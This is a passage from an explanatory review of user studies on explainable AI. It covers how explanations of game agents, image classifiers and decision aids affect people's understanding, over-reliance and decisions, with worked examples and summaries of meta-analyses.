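For each of 14 decisions, people predicted what the agent would attack before seeing its choice and the explanation, so each explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions for four basic ideas, worth 25% each, with small adjustments for finer points and mistakes.

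Only the group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group that saw none (p = 0.005). Either explanation alone may still have helped, since with about 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the team pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

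Some of the improvement may be shallow. One of the four basic ideas was that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the reward bars, which the researchers had introduced as the agent's prediction of its future score. Some of those 36 may have been repeating what the researchers had told them.

Eight other people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked allies at random to explore, and its estimates still included those losses. People could hardly have noticed this problem by watching the trained agent, which seemed never to attack an ally unless it had no other option.

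The predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved with practice. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere when a tank was threatening an ally, none of the four groups did better than guessing. On three other decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. The correct answer for one of these was simply the enemy with the lowest health, and people without explanations often chose it. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account and got it wrong. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

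### Explanations that people can check

Reviewing their experiments in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues speculate that people may struggle to form a coherent picture of an AI that has no coherent model of its own. Their first agent only estimated points, so they built a second agent that predicts what will happen next.

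The agent plays a custom game in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two AI players buy troops and send them along two lanes to destroy each other's bases. For each promising purchase, the agent predicts how the opponent will respond and what the battlefield will look like afterwards. It repeats this for another round, estimates its chance of winning from each result, and works back to the best purchase. These predictions form a *search tree*, a branching diagram of possible futures, which can itself serve as the explanation.

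In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations improve understanding in a study of 22 people. Everyone watched the same agent, and only the explanation differed. Half saw a tree showing two rounds of predictions, while the other half saw only the tree's first level, which showed the possible purchases and the agent's rating of each. People with the fuller tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. Ten of the 11 people with the fuller tree made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 in the other group.

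These counts don't measure understanding, because a fuller tree gives people more to comment on and the researchers did not score whether the comments were right. The content of the criticisms is more informative. With the short tree, people disagreed with the agent's strategy, asking for instance why it hadn't spent its money. The fuller tree also let them compare the agent's predictions with events. One person, who knew nothing about neural networks, caught the agent in a mistake about the game, writing, "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong." (Immortals and marines are types of troops.)

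### A procedure for using an explanation

The Oregon State researchers noticed that people had to work out how to study the agent as well as what it was doing. They adapted the *after-action review*, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. Their version, AAR/AI, has seven steps. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the person then says what should happen, what did happen, why it happened, and what they would change. At the end, they sum up what they have learned about the agent.

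*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure with 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. All saw the same search trees, which contained ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would soon have two immortals, although the opponent's only building for making them could make just one per round. The flaws had arisen naturally in training, but the team exaggerated some that people in pilot studies had rarely found.

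The 33 people who used the procedure did better on every measure.

| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten flaws found) | 23% | 8% |
| Precision (share of reports that were real flaws) | 18% | 12% |

Precision also rose, although more reports usually mean more false alarms. The increase was only just significant (p = 0.046). Measured by recall, people using the procedure found about three times as many flaws. Khanna and colleagues also calculate that these people were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference.

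The procedure combined several changes. People who used it answered additional questions about why the agent had acted and what they would change, had to finish one branch of the tree before starting another, and could label the problems they found. They also spent significantly more time on the task, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. The people who found the most flaws tended to use labels that referred to AI, arithmetic or the game, but they may have done so because they already understood more.

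The experiment shows most clearly that people got little from the explanation when they had to work through it on their own. The search tree displayed all ten flaws, but after a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, people without the procedure found fewer than one on average. Even people with the procedure missed more than three quarters of the flaws. Most of their reports concerned things that the researchers did not count as flaws, partly because everyone had been told to report anything that looked like a problem.

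### When there is a rule to explain, and when there isn't

Charles River Analytics began with Amidar, a 1980s video game in which the player visits every part of a board while dodging enemies. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report that their agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge cleverly. They wanted to explain its moves with statements such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there".

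The researchers could not get sensible explanations. When they varied the situation, the agent's reactions followed no consistent pattern. They eventually suspected the agent instead of the explanation method, and tested it on boards with fewer enemies or with some areas already marked as visited. These changes should have made the game easier or made no difference, but the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met. The researchers compare it to an actor who leaves the stage because the script says so, and who can't say what he would have done in a different scene. A faithful explanation of such an agent would be little more than a list of situations and moves, and wouldn't help anyone predict what it would do in a new situation.

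For their main study, the team moved to a small StarCraft II game in which a player defends a base with two groups of five marines and can control both groups or hand one over to an AI agent. A first attempt had failed because the agent's behaviour was too complicated to explain in the hour available, so the researchers built the agent to fail in about a third of the rounds, according to simple rules. Under one rule, the agent stopped attacking and only walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

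People played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after receiving explanations. The explanations showed which conditions had led to a particular action and highlighted them on a replay. Afterwards people understood the agent better, scored higher, and made better choices about when to use it. Some also positioned their own troops to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the agent would not fail. They could hardly have done this without knowing the rule, so it is good evidence that they had learned something specific and true about the agent.

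It is harder to say how much of the higher score came from the explanations, because everyone received them last, after the most practice. Druce and colleagues say they found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations, which suggests that practice wasn't the only cause. But their account of the study doesn't give the number of participants, and it describes no group that played for equally long without explanations. People also received guidance along with the explanations. An experimenter led them through a tutorial and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on their meaning several times before they explored on their own.

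The team introduced this routine because players held on to mistaken ideas. The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, whose commercial AI opponents rarely fail in strange ways. Some saw the agent fail a few times and wanted nothing more to do with it. Others described it as if it were a person, saying, for example, that it was scared of big enemies. Some understood a correct explanation but still rejected it, reasoning that no human would fail like that.

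They were right that the rule was odd, since researchers had made it up. But real systems can also fail in ways that no human would, as the Amidar agent did. Herman foresaw this problem with user tests, which can favour explanations that match people's expectations. The StarCraft agent was also unusually easy to explain, because each failure followed a rule that fits in one sentence. An operator whose machine fails for many minor reasons can't expect the same benefit.

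### Choosing examples that teach

The Rutgers team explained image classifiers by showing people examples from the training data. Its method, *Bayesian teaching*, treats an explanation as a lesson. To choose the lesson, the team uses a *learner model*, a program that stands in for the person. It gives the learner many different small sets of examples and checks how likely each set makes it to reach the AI's answer. In symbols,

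*P(D | Θ) ∝ P(Θ | D) × P(D)*

where *D* is a set of examples, *Θ* is the AI's answer, *P(Θ | D)* is the probability that the learner reaches this answer after seeing *D*, and *P(D)* is any prior preference for certain sets, such as smaller ones. Suppose there are three possible sets and no prior preference, and the learner reaches the AI's answer with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3. These add up to 1.8, so the method would choose the first set with probability 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5, the second with 0.33 and the third with 0.17. The lesson aims at the AI's answer whether or not that answer is correct.

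*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the method with lay people. Each person saw a photo and two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and was asked which one the AI had chosen. One group of 66 also saw four well-chosen examples, with saliency maps on all the pictures. Another group of 76 saw only the photo and the labels. The researchers picked the photos so that the AI was wrong on two thirds of them.

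| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All photos | 49.8% | 55.0% |

People without explanations mostly assumed that the AI saw what they saw, so they expected it to be right whenever the answer was obvious to them. Explanations weakened this assumption. They helped people predict the AI's mistakes, as DARPA's summary also reports, but made them doubt some of its correct answers.

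If the AI were right 90% of the time and these rates stayed the same, explanations would make people's predictions less accurate overall. People would correctly predict 0.9 × 85.3 + 0.1 × 32.5 = 80% of its answers without explanations and 0.9 × 78.9 + 0.1 × 44.0 = 75% with them. Explanations would improve the total only if the AI was wrong in more than about 36% of cases. Predicting mistakes may matter more than the total, but even with explanations people anticipated only 44% of mistakes, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

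Yang and colleagues ran further conditions, with 631 people, to separate the effects of saliency maps and examples. The saliency maps helped people predict the AI's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Well-chosen examples helped more than random ones when the AI was right, but not significantly more when it was wrong. Chosen and random examples together made no significant difference compared with no examples. Similarly, the learner model identified which examples would help people predict the AI's correct answers, but not which would help them predict its mistakes.

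The team then tested explanations of an AI system that diagnoses collapsed lungs from X-rays (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Explainable AI for medical imaging*). Seven radiology residents and a medical student each diagnosed eight X-rays and predicted the AI's diagnosis of each. Before each prediction, they saw a heatmap of the X-ray and four examples from the training data, two that the AI had classified correctly and two that it had got wrong. On average, they predicted six of the eight AI diagnoses correctly. The AI was right on only four of the eight X-rays, so someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed that the AI always agreed would have predicted four.

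Turek's briefing presents this as a success, noting that radiologists predicted the algorithm better than they predicted the disease. But nobody made predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show that explanations helped. The heatmap also nearly revealed the AI's answer. It showed the AI's calculated probability of a collapse for each pixel, and the AI based its conclusion on how many pixels had a high probability. A radiologist who saw a large bright patch could guess that the AI had found a collapse without learning why.

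In the second part of the study, participants saw 16 more X-rays, this time with the AI's conclusion, and said whether they would certify the AI for similar images. They approved it in 46 of 64 cases where it was right and 25 of 64 where it was wrong. Adding the four examples to the heatmap made no reliable difference. Participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with its diagnosis. They gave this agreement as a reason in 16 of the 25 mistaken approvals, which suggests they had misread the X-ray themselves.

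### Who benefits, and when

Averages can hide a display that helps at one moment and misleads at the next. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, found such a case by changing how they scored predictions. Their 69 participants predicted 17 moves by an AI agent in an expanded version of noughts and crosses. Researchers usually mark such predictions right or wrong. Hamid and colleagues instead used the agent's own estimates to measure how far off each one was:

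*loss in value = value of the agent's move − value of the predicted move*

Suppose the agent scores its own move at 60. One person predicts a move the agent scores at 55, and another predicts one it scores at −30. Both predictions are wrong, but the first move scores only 5 points below the agent's choice, while the second scores 90 below. The first person may understand the agent quite well.

Half of the participants used the original explanations, and the other half used a version that the designers had revised to suit a wider range of people. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the versions on only one of the 17 moves, while the new measure showed differences on six. The revised version listed the five best moves the agent had considered on its last turn, and more than a third of the people who used it said they found this useful. The list helped on three of the six moves,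 because the game had continued in the same direction. On the other three, the list was out of date because the latest move had changed the game, but people kept choosing from it. They used the list as a shortcut and did not learn how the agent evaluated a position.

The effects also varied with how people approach problems. On one move, the revised version disadvantaged people who tended, for example, to avoid risks with technology and gather all the information before acting, while other people did well with both versions. On another, it helped the cautious people and made no difference to the rest. Women's predictions were closer than men's with both versions. These findings are suggestive at best, because the researchers picked the six moves after seeing the results and then divided about 35 people per version into smaller groups. Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, who include some of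 the same researchers, have since worked with three product teams at companies. The teams found 83 places where an AI product served some kinds of users poorly and devised fixes for 47 of them.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 people saw a moment from the game with one of four kinds of explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had, so someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

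| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its points over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers based on the sentence were barely better than chance. When they were "very confident" in those answers, they were right only 21% of the time. The forecast's modest success came almost entirely from one goal. It showed negative points only for the agent that was trying to lose a life, so people could identify that agent from the minus signs.

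The video did best, although it gives the least information about how the agent works. It shows what the agent does, and watching what somebody does is often the easiest way to find out what they want. A developer who needs to know why an agent confuses two situations would learn much less from it.

### Explanation or instruction?

In the study by Towers and colleagues, participants took a median of 14 minutes to complete the whole survey, which included four unfamiliar kinds of explanation, and several said they were confused. In the Charles River study, an experimenter coached people through the explanations, and they learned to work around the agent's failures. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but together with the review experiment they suggest that much of the benefit of an explanation depends on what people do with it.

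The explanation still has to contain information about the flaw. Even careful reviewers would not have discovered that the first Oregon State agent predicted penalties for harming its allies without seeing its estimates, because this hardly showed in its behaviour. They would also have missed the false predictions in the search tree. An explanation therefore seems necessary for finding hidden flaws, but far from sufficient.

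For other purposes, the procedure might produce much of the improvement without any explanation. Someone who has to say what an agent should do, watch what it does and account for the difference may learn to predict it from its behaviour alone. To test this, researchers would need four groups working for the same length of time: one with the explanation, one with the procedure, one with both and one with neither. None of these experiments had that design. Dodge and colleagues consider predicting an action before seeing it an important part of the procedure, but they acknowledge that they never tested its benefit separately.

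Their review concludes that taking in an explanation is a form of learning. If so, the time a person can spend matters as much as the quality of the explanation. An operator who will work with the same machine for months has time for a 40-minute tutorial and a seven-step review. A patient or a loan applicant may see a single explanation once and doesn't have that time, so results from trained participants are weak evidence of what that person would understand.

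## Do explanations improve trust, reliance and decisions?

People can understand a system better and still follow its advice when that advice is wrong. Gunning and Aha reported that DARPA's teams therefore tested trust and task performance as well as understanding. But a higher trust rating may be a bad sign if the system is sometimes wrong.

### Why more trust is not better trust

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of them right. Ann always agrees with it, so she also scores 80. Ben follows 72 of its 80 right answers and 8 of its 20 wrong ones. He overrules the other 12 wrong answers and, since the questions are yes-or-no, gets those 12 right. His score is 72 + 12 = 84. Ben agrees with the AI less often than Ann does but makes better decisions.

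*Over-reliance* means following an AI system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its answer when it is right. Ann over-relies on the AI 20 times and never under-relies on it. Ben does each 8 times. In general,

*score = right answers followed + wrong answers rejected*

An explanation therefore improves the score only if it increases the number of right answers people follow by more than it increases the number of wrong ones. The score treats rejecting a right answer and following a wrong one as equally bad. If rejecting a correct cancer warning is much worse than following a false one, Ann may be the safer user.

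Cleo knows that the AI is right 80% of the time, so she decides to match her trust to its accuracy by following 80 of its 100 answers, chosen at random. On average, 64 of the answers she follows are right and 16 are wrong.

| User | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Agreements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |
| Cleo | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |

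Cleo's trust matches the AI's average accuracy, but she would do better if she always agreed with it. Ben benefits because he can partly tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explanations. Researchers typically measured trust with questionnaires or by counting how often people agreed with the AI. Only about half of the studies found that explanations increased trust. We can't distinguish Ben from Cleo by counting agreements, and Ann would probably score highest on a questionnaire.

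For yes-or-no questions, researchers can work out over-reliance if they also know the number of errors people made:

*wrong answers followed = (agreements + errors − the AI's right answers) / 2*

Ben agreed 80 times and made 16 errors, which gives (80 + 16 − 80) / 2 = 8. Cleo made 32 errors, which gives 16.

### Checking an AI's answers about cooking videos

One study funded by the DARPA program measured reliance as well as what people thought of the system. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) built a system that answers questions about cooking videos, such as "Did the person cut the orange on the plate?" A neural network labels the actions, objects and places in each frame. A second model, which calculates how likely each activity is over time, uses these labels to answer the question and explain the answer. The explanation marks the relevant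 parts of the video, which people can click to play. It also shows a score for each element (in this example, cutting, orange and plate) and lists the three most likely combinations.

The team analysed results from 156 people recruited online, who each answered 20 questions. Some had only the video, and others also saw the AI's answers. Of those who saw the answers, some also received the real explanations, while others received false ones taken from different questions. The AI was right on 16 of the 20 questions, and people learned the correct answer after each one.

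People with real explanations made fewer errors and worked faster than both people who saw only the AI's answers and people who had no AI. Without explanations, the AI's answers made no significant difference. People with false explanations also worked faster than people who saw only the answers, but they made more errors, even more than people without the AI.

People who saw only the answers agreed with the AI about 80% of the time. Real explanations increased agreement and false ones reduced it. Agreement can rise and errors can fall without people getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes, so these results don't establish Nourani and colleagues' interpretation that real explanations helped people spot them. Suppose that for every 100 answers, agreements rise from 80 to 86 and errors fall from 16 to 12. By the formula above, people now follow 9 wrong answers instead of 8, and the improvement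 comes entirely from following 77 right answers instead of 72.

The reported results show that real explanations reduced under-reliance and false ones increased it, but not how either affected over-reliance. They are still better evidence about calibrated trust than a questionnaire would be, because the researchers compared people's decisions with the correct answers.

The participants then predicted the AI's answers to 20 new questions. Explanations made no significant difference to their predictions or their estimates of the AI's accuracy. This doesn't fit the proposal by IHMC's researchers that an explanation first improves a person's mental model, which then improves their performance. Nourani and colleagues suspect that people had seen too few of the AI's mistakes to learn when it fails.

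The explanations probably helped in a simpler way, by showing people where to look. Someone who plays the marked part of the video can see whether there is an orange on the plate without knowing how the AI works. If the explanation is false, they play the wrong part, see no orange, and may reject a correct "yes". In the nutrition app experiment, empty explanations increased trust, but people had nothing to check them against.

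### A self-driving car that takes advice

Turek reported that letting people advise a self-driving car increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone. The published test behind this result was small. In *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, which the DARPA program also funded, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) trained a driving model that puts its observations into words. It might write that the light is red, turn this into a command to stop, and plan its path and speed accordingly. A person can supply an observation the model has missed.

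In a driving simulator, the model failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at a stop marking on the road. After the researchers told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign", it failed less often.

Kim and colleagues recruited 20 people online to watch the car and rate their trust from 1 to 5. Ten saw only its behaviour. The other ten also saw which parts of the image the model was using, read its explanations, and watched the car before and after it received advice. Explanations raised the ratings slightly, and seeing the car take advice raised them significantly.

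This test measured how much people trusted the car, but not whether their trust was calibrated, since nobody had to decide when to let the car drive or when to take over. The car failed less often with advice, but the advice supplied exactly the information it had missed. People who see a car stop at a red light only after someone tells it the light is red have reason to trust it with an alert passenger and to distrust it without one, and a single trust rating can't express both.

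People also seem to have watched the car take advice without choosing it themselves. If so, the result is little help in judging how much people would trust a car they had corrected themselves, or whether their advice would make it safer.

### When people accept more advice, good and bad

Two further studies posed a more serious problem for the program's aims. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of preregistered randomised experiments with 3,800 people. Participants saw models that behaved identically but differed in the number of features they used and in whether people could see how they worked. Any difference in people's decisions therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

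People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its predictions when this would have helped them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake by the model, apparently because it gave them too much information to take in.

Suppose a model values flats by adding a fixed amount for each bathroom, and so badly overvalues a tiny flat with three bathrooms. Someone who sees only the estimate may find it absurd, but someone who also sees the calculation may concentrate on checking the arithmetic, find it correct and accept the estimate.

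These results are a problem both for researchers who put faithfulness first and for those who test explanations by forward simulation. An explanation that displays the model's own workings is as faithful as an explanation can be, and people understood it well enough to predict what the model would do, but they still did not rely on the model appropriately.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people and an AI together do better than either alone. In earlier studies, explanations had improved decisions only when the AI by itself was more accurate than people, whether they worked alone or with the AI. Then an explanation can help merely by persuading people to follow the AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that following it blindly would gain them little.

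Across three datasets, people working with the AI performed better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. Instead, they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

Ben's case shows how such an explanation can fail to improve decisions. Suppose it leads him to follow 75 right answers instead of 72, and 11 wrong ones instead of 8. He now agrees with the AI 86 times instead of 80, but after adding the 9 wrong answers he still rejects, his score is 75 + 9 = 84, the same as before. A researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that the explanation had worked. Ben already followed most of the right answers, so making the AI more persuasive can add only a few correct decisions and could cause a larger number of mistakes.

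### Making answers cheaper to check

In reply to findings like these, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people over-rely on an AI less when checking its explanation takes less effort than doing the task themselves. On this view, people often follow an AI to save effort, so an explanation that is as hard to check as the original problem gives them no reason to stop.

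In an invented example, a person earns 10 cents for each correct answer, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Always following the AI earns 8 cents per question on average and getting every answer right earns 10, so checking is worth 2 cents. Someone who values their time at 1 cent per 10 seconds should check only when it takes less than 20 seconds.

| What the person could do | Time needed | Cost | Average gain | Worth doing? |
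|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem alone | 60 seconds | 6 cents | 2 cents | No |
| Check a difficult explanation | 40 seconds | 4 cents | 2 cents | No |
| Check an easy explanation | 5 seconds | 0.5 cents | 2 cents | Yes |

Checking the difficult explanation takes less time than doing the task, but this person still has no reason to check it. An explanation must therefore take less effort to check than the task itself, and little effort relative to the consequences of a mistake. If a correct answer earned 50 cents, checking would be worth 10 cents, and the person should be willing to solve the whole problem alone.

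The cooking videos fit this account well. Most videos in the collection last about two minutes, but playing the marked part takes much less time. Highlighting words in a film review, Fok and Weld's example, saves far less time.

This reply doesn't help with questions that nobody can check in time. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant has the income an explanation mentions, but not that the applicant will repay. Checking the income faster may reduce one kind of mistake without reducing the main uncertainty.

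### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested *cognitive forcing functions*, features of a system that prompt people to think analytically, such as asking for a person's own answer before showing the AI's. These features reduced over-reliance on the AI significantly more than simply showing people explanations did. The result resembles Oregon State's finding that people discovered more of an agent's flaws when a procedure made them work through its explanations.

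The experiment also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A company that chose the design users said they preferred could therefore pick the one that led to worse decisions.

People with a high *need for cognition*, a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more than others. In a hospital, forcing staff to think first might mainly help those who were already inclined to question the AI, but it would take up everyone's time.

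A test of a design meant to reduce over-reliance has to count both the wrong answers people accept and the right answers they reject. If a prompt to think led Ben to reject four more wrong answers but also six more right ones, his score would fall from 84 to 82.

### What the combined studies show

Because individual experiments disagree, some researchers have combined their results statistically in *meta-analyses*. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of non-generative AI, and found a correlation of about 0.19 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.19 gives roughly 0.04, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

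Even this weak relationship is hard to interpret. Atf and Lewis report that 60 of the studies mainly used questionnaires to measure trust, while the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. Neither approach shows by itself whether the trust was deserved. People may also rate both the explanations and their trust higher simply because they like the system.

Atf and Lewis define trust to include both "trust empowerment", in which people get all the relevant information and decide for themselves, and "trust enforcement", in which someone presents selected information to make them trust a system. A stronger correlation could therefore mean that explanations had become more persuasive. Atf and Lewis recommend that designers work on making systems trustworthy, even if people don't immediately trust them.

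Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked at performance in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. An effect size is one measured difference, so an experiment with several conditions can contribute more than one. Each paper had to report how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well they performed together.

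To compare such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference in average performance by the typical spread of the scores. On this scale, 0.2 counts as a small difference and 0.5 as a medium one. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Giving an explanation or showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to either result.

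Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
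| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People trying to spot fake reviews could hardly tell when the AI was wrong, so some of their corrections made things worse. People identifying birds knew enough to keep many of the AI's right answers and reject many of its wrong ones.

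Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations and more to who does which part of a task. But their evidence about explanations is indirect, because the effect sizes they compared, with and without explanations, often came from different experiments with different tasks and participants. If researchers tend to add explanations when a task is hard for people, for instance, the comparison could hide a benefit. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people with and without explanations on the same tasks, and also found no added benefit.

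### When the AI is a language model

Most of this evidence predates the wide use of language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers. By 26 October 2026, they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis.

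The overall pattern had hardly changed. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

This time, explanations did seem to matter, because people gained more from the AI, compared with working alone, when it provided one (p = 0.002). But this part of the analysis was exploratory. It covered many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The agents could also have misread how an experiment worked, although a second AI system that checked samples of their decisions found no incorrect averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked.

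The result also concerns only the gain over people working alone. An explanation can increase that gain merely by being persuasive, as the random heatmaps probably did. Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work between people and AI was linked to better results on both of their measures, but they report no such link between explanations and outperforming the better of the person or the AI working alone.

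Explanations from a language model may also help in a way that a heatmap can't, because a doctor can learn something from a stated reason even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, as with the model that lists evidence for and against a diagnosis. In an experiment that only compared answers with and without reasons, this would show up as a benefit of explanation, although the doctor would know no more about the model.

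Fluent reasons could also make a wrong answer more convincing, and a pooled improvement over people working alone doesn't show how often this happens.

### Does an average of zero refute the user-centred view?

If an explanation is good only for a particular person and purpose, its effect should vary with the user and the task. Suppose researchers test explanations on ten tasks. On four of them, people can use the explanation to check the AI's answer, and they score 6 points higher on each. On the other six, the explanation only makes the AI more persuasive, and they score 4 points lower on each. The gains and losses both total 24 points, so the average effect is zero even though explanations changed scores on every task.

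In the cooking video experiment, real explanations reduced errors and false ones increased them. An analyst who recorded only that both groups saw an explanation would combine a benefit with a harm, and might conclude that explanations have little effect.

The average effect of zero doesn't refute the user-centred view, since it could plausibly result from mixing different tasks. But it doesn't confirm the view either, because the average would also be zero if explanations never affected anyone's decisions. The view gains support only if researchers can predict which explanations will help with which tasks. Otherwise, its defenders can dismiss any contrary result by blaming a badly chosen task.

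Checking an explanation takes effort, which implies that explanations will reduce over-reliance where people can check them quickly and where mistakes are serious enough to make checking worthwhile. The experiments that Fok and Weld list fit this prediction, but only in hindsight.

The 2024 meta-analysis compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Nearly 98% of the variation in the results reflected something other than chance differences between samples, so a single average is a poor guide to any one task. That figure describes how people and AI perform together in general, not how much the effect of explanations varies. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other conditions, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

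These averages also measure only how well people do a task with an AI's help. They don't show whether an explanation helps a rejected applicant contest a decision or a developer find a shortcut in a model.

The evidence counts against the assumption that adding an explanation will normally improve decisions. For example, a hospital that adds heatmaps to its X-ray classifier should expect little benefit unless its radiologists can use them to tell true flags from false ones faster than they could by reading the X-ray without them.

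## Do simplified tasks and stand-in users predict real use?

A hospital could test whether heatmaps help its own radiologists at work, but researchers seldom run such tests. Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 20% of projects that evaluate explanations involve people. Many of those projects recruit people online and give them an easier proxy for the real task. This makes sense only if explanations that do well on the proxy also help in practice, which some researchers have checked.

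### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with a real one. People saw 24 photos of meals, and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. One kind of explanation showed four plates the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. For a plate of churros with chocolate, the similar plates were sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. For a plate with apples and beets, the list included avocado and bacon.

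In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and used the explanation to predict the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw only the answers, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who received explanations saw each kind for half of the photos.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
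| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

A designer who went by the accuracy of people's predictions would have concluded that either explanation would do. In the real task, people caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates. But 63% of them preferred the AI that listed ingredients, so a designer who went by preference would have chosen the explanation that left more mistakes uncorrected.

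Preferences in the proxy task went the other way, with 62% saying they would rather use the AI that showed similar plates, the explanation that later helped people catch mistakes. With only two explanations to rank, any measure has an even chance of picking the better one. The experiments therefore show that results from a proxy task may not carry over, but not how often this happens. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

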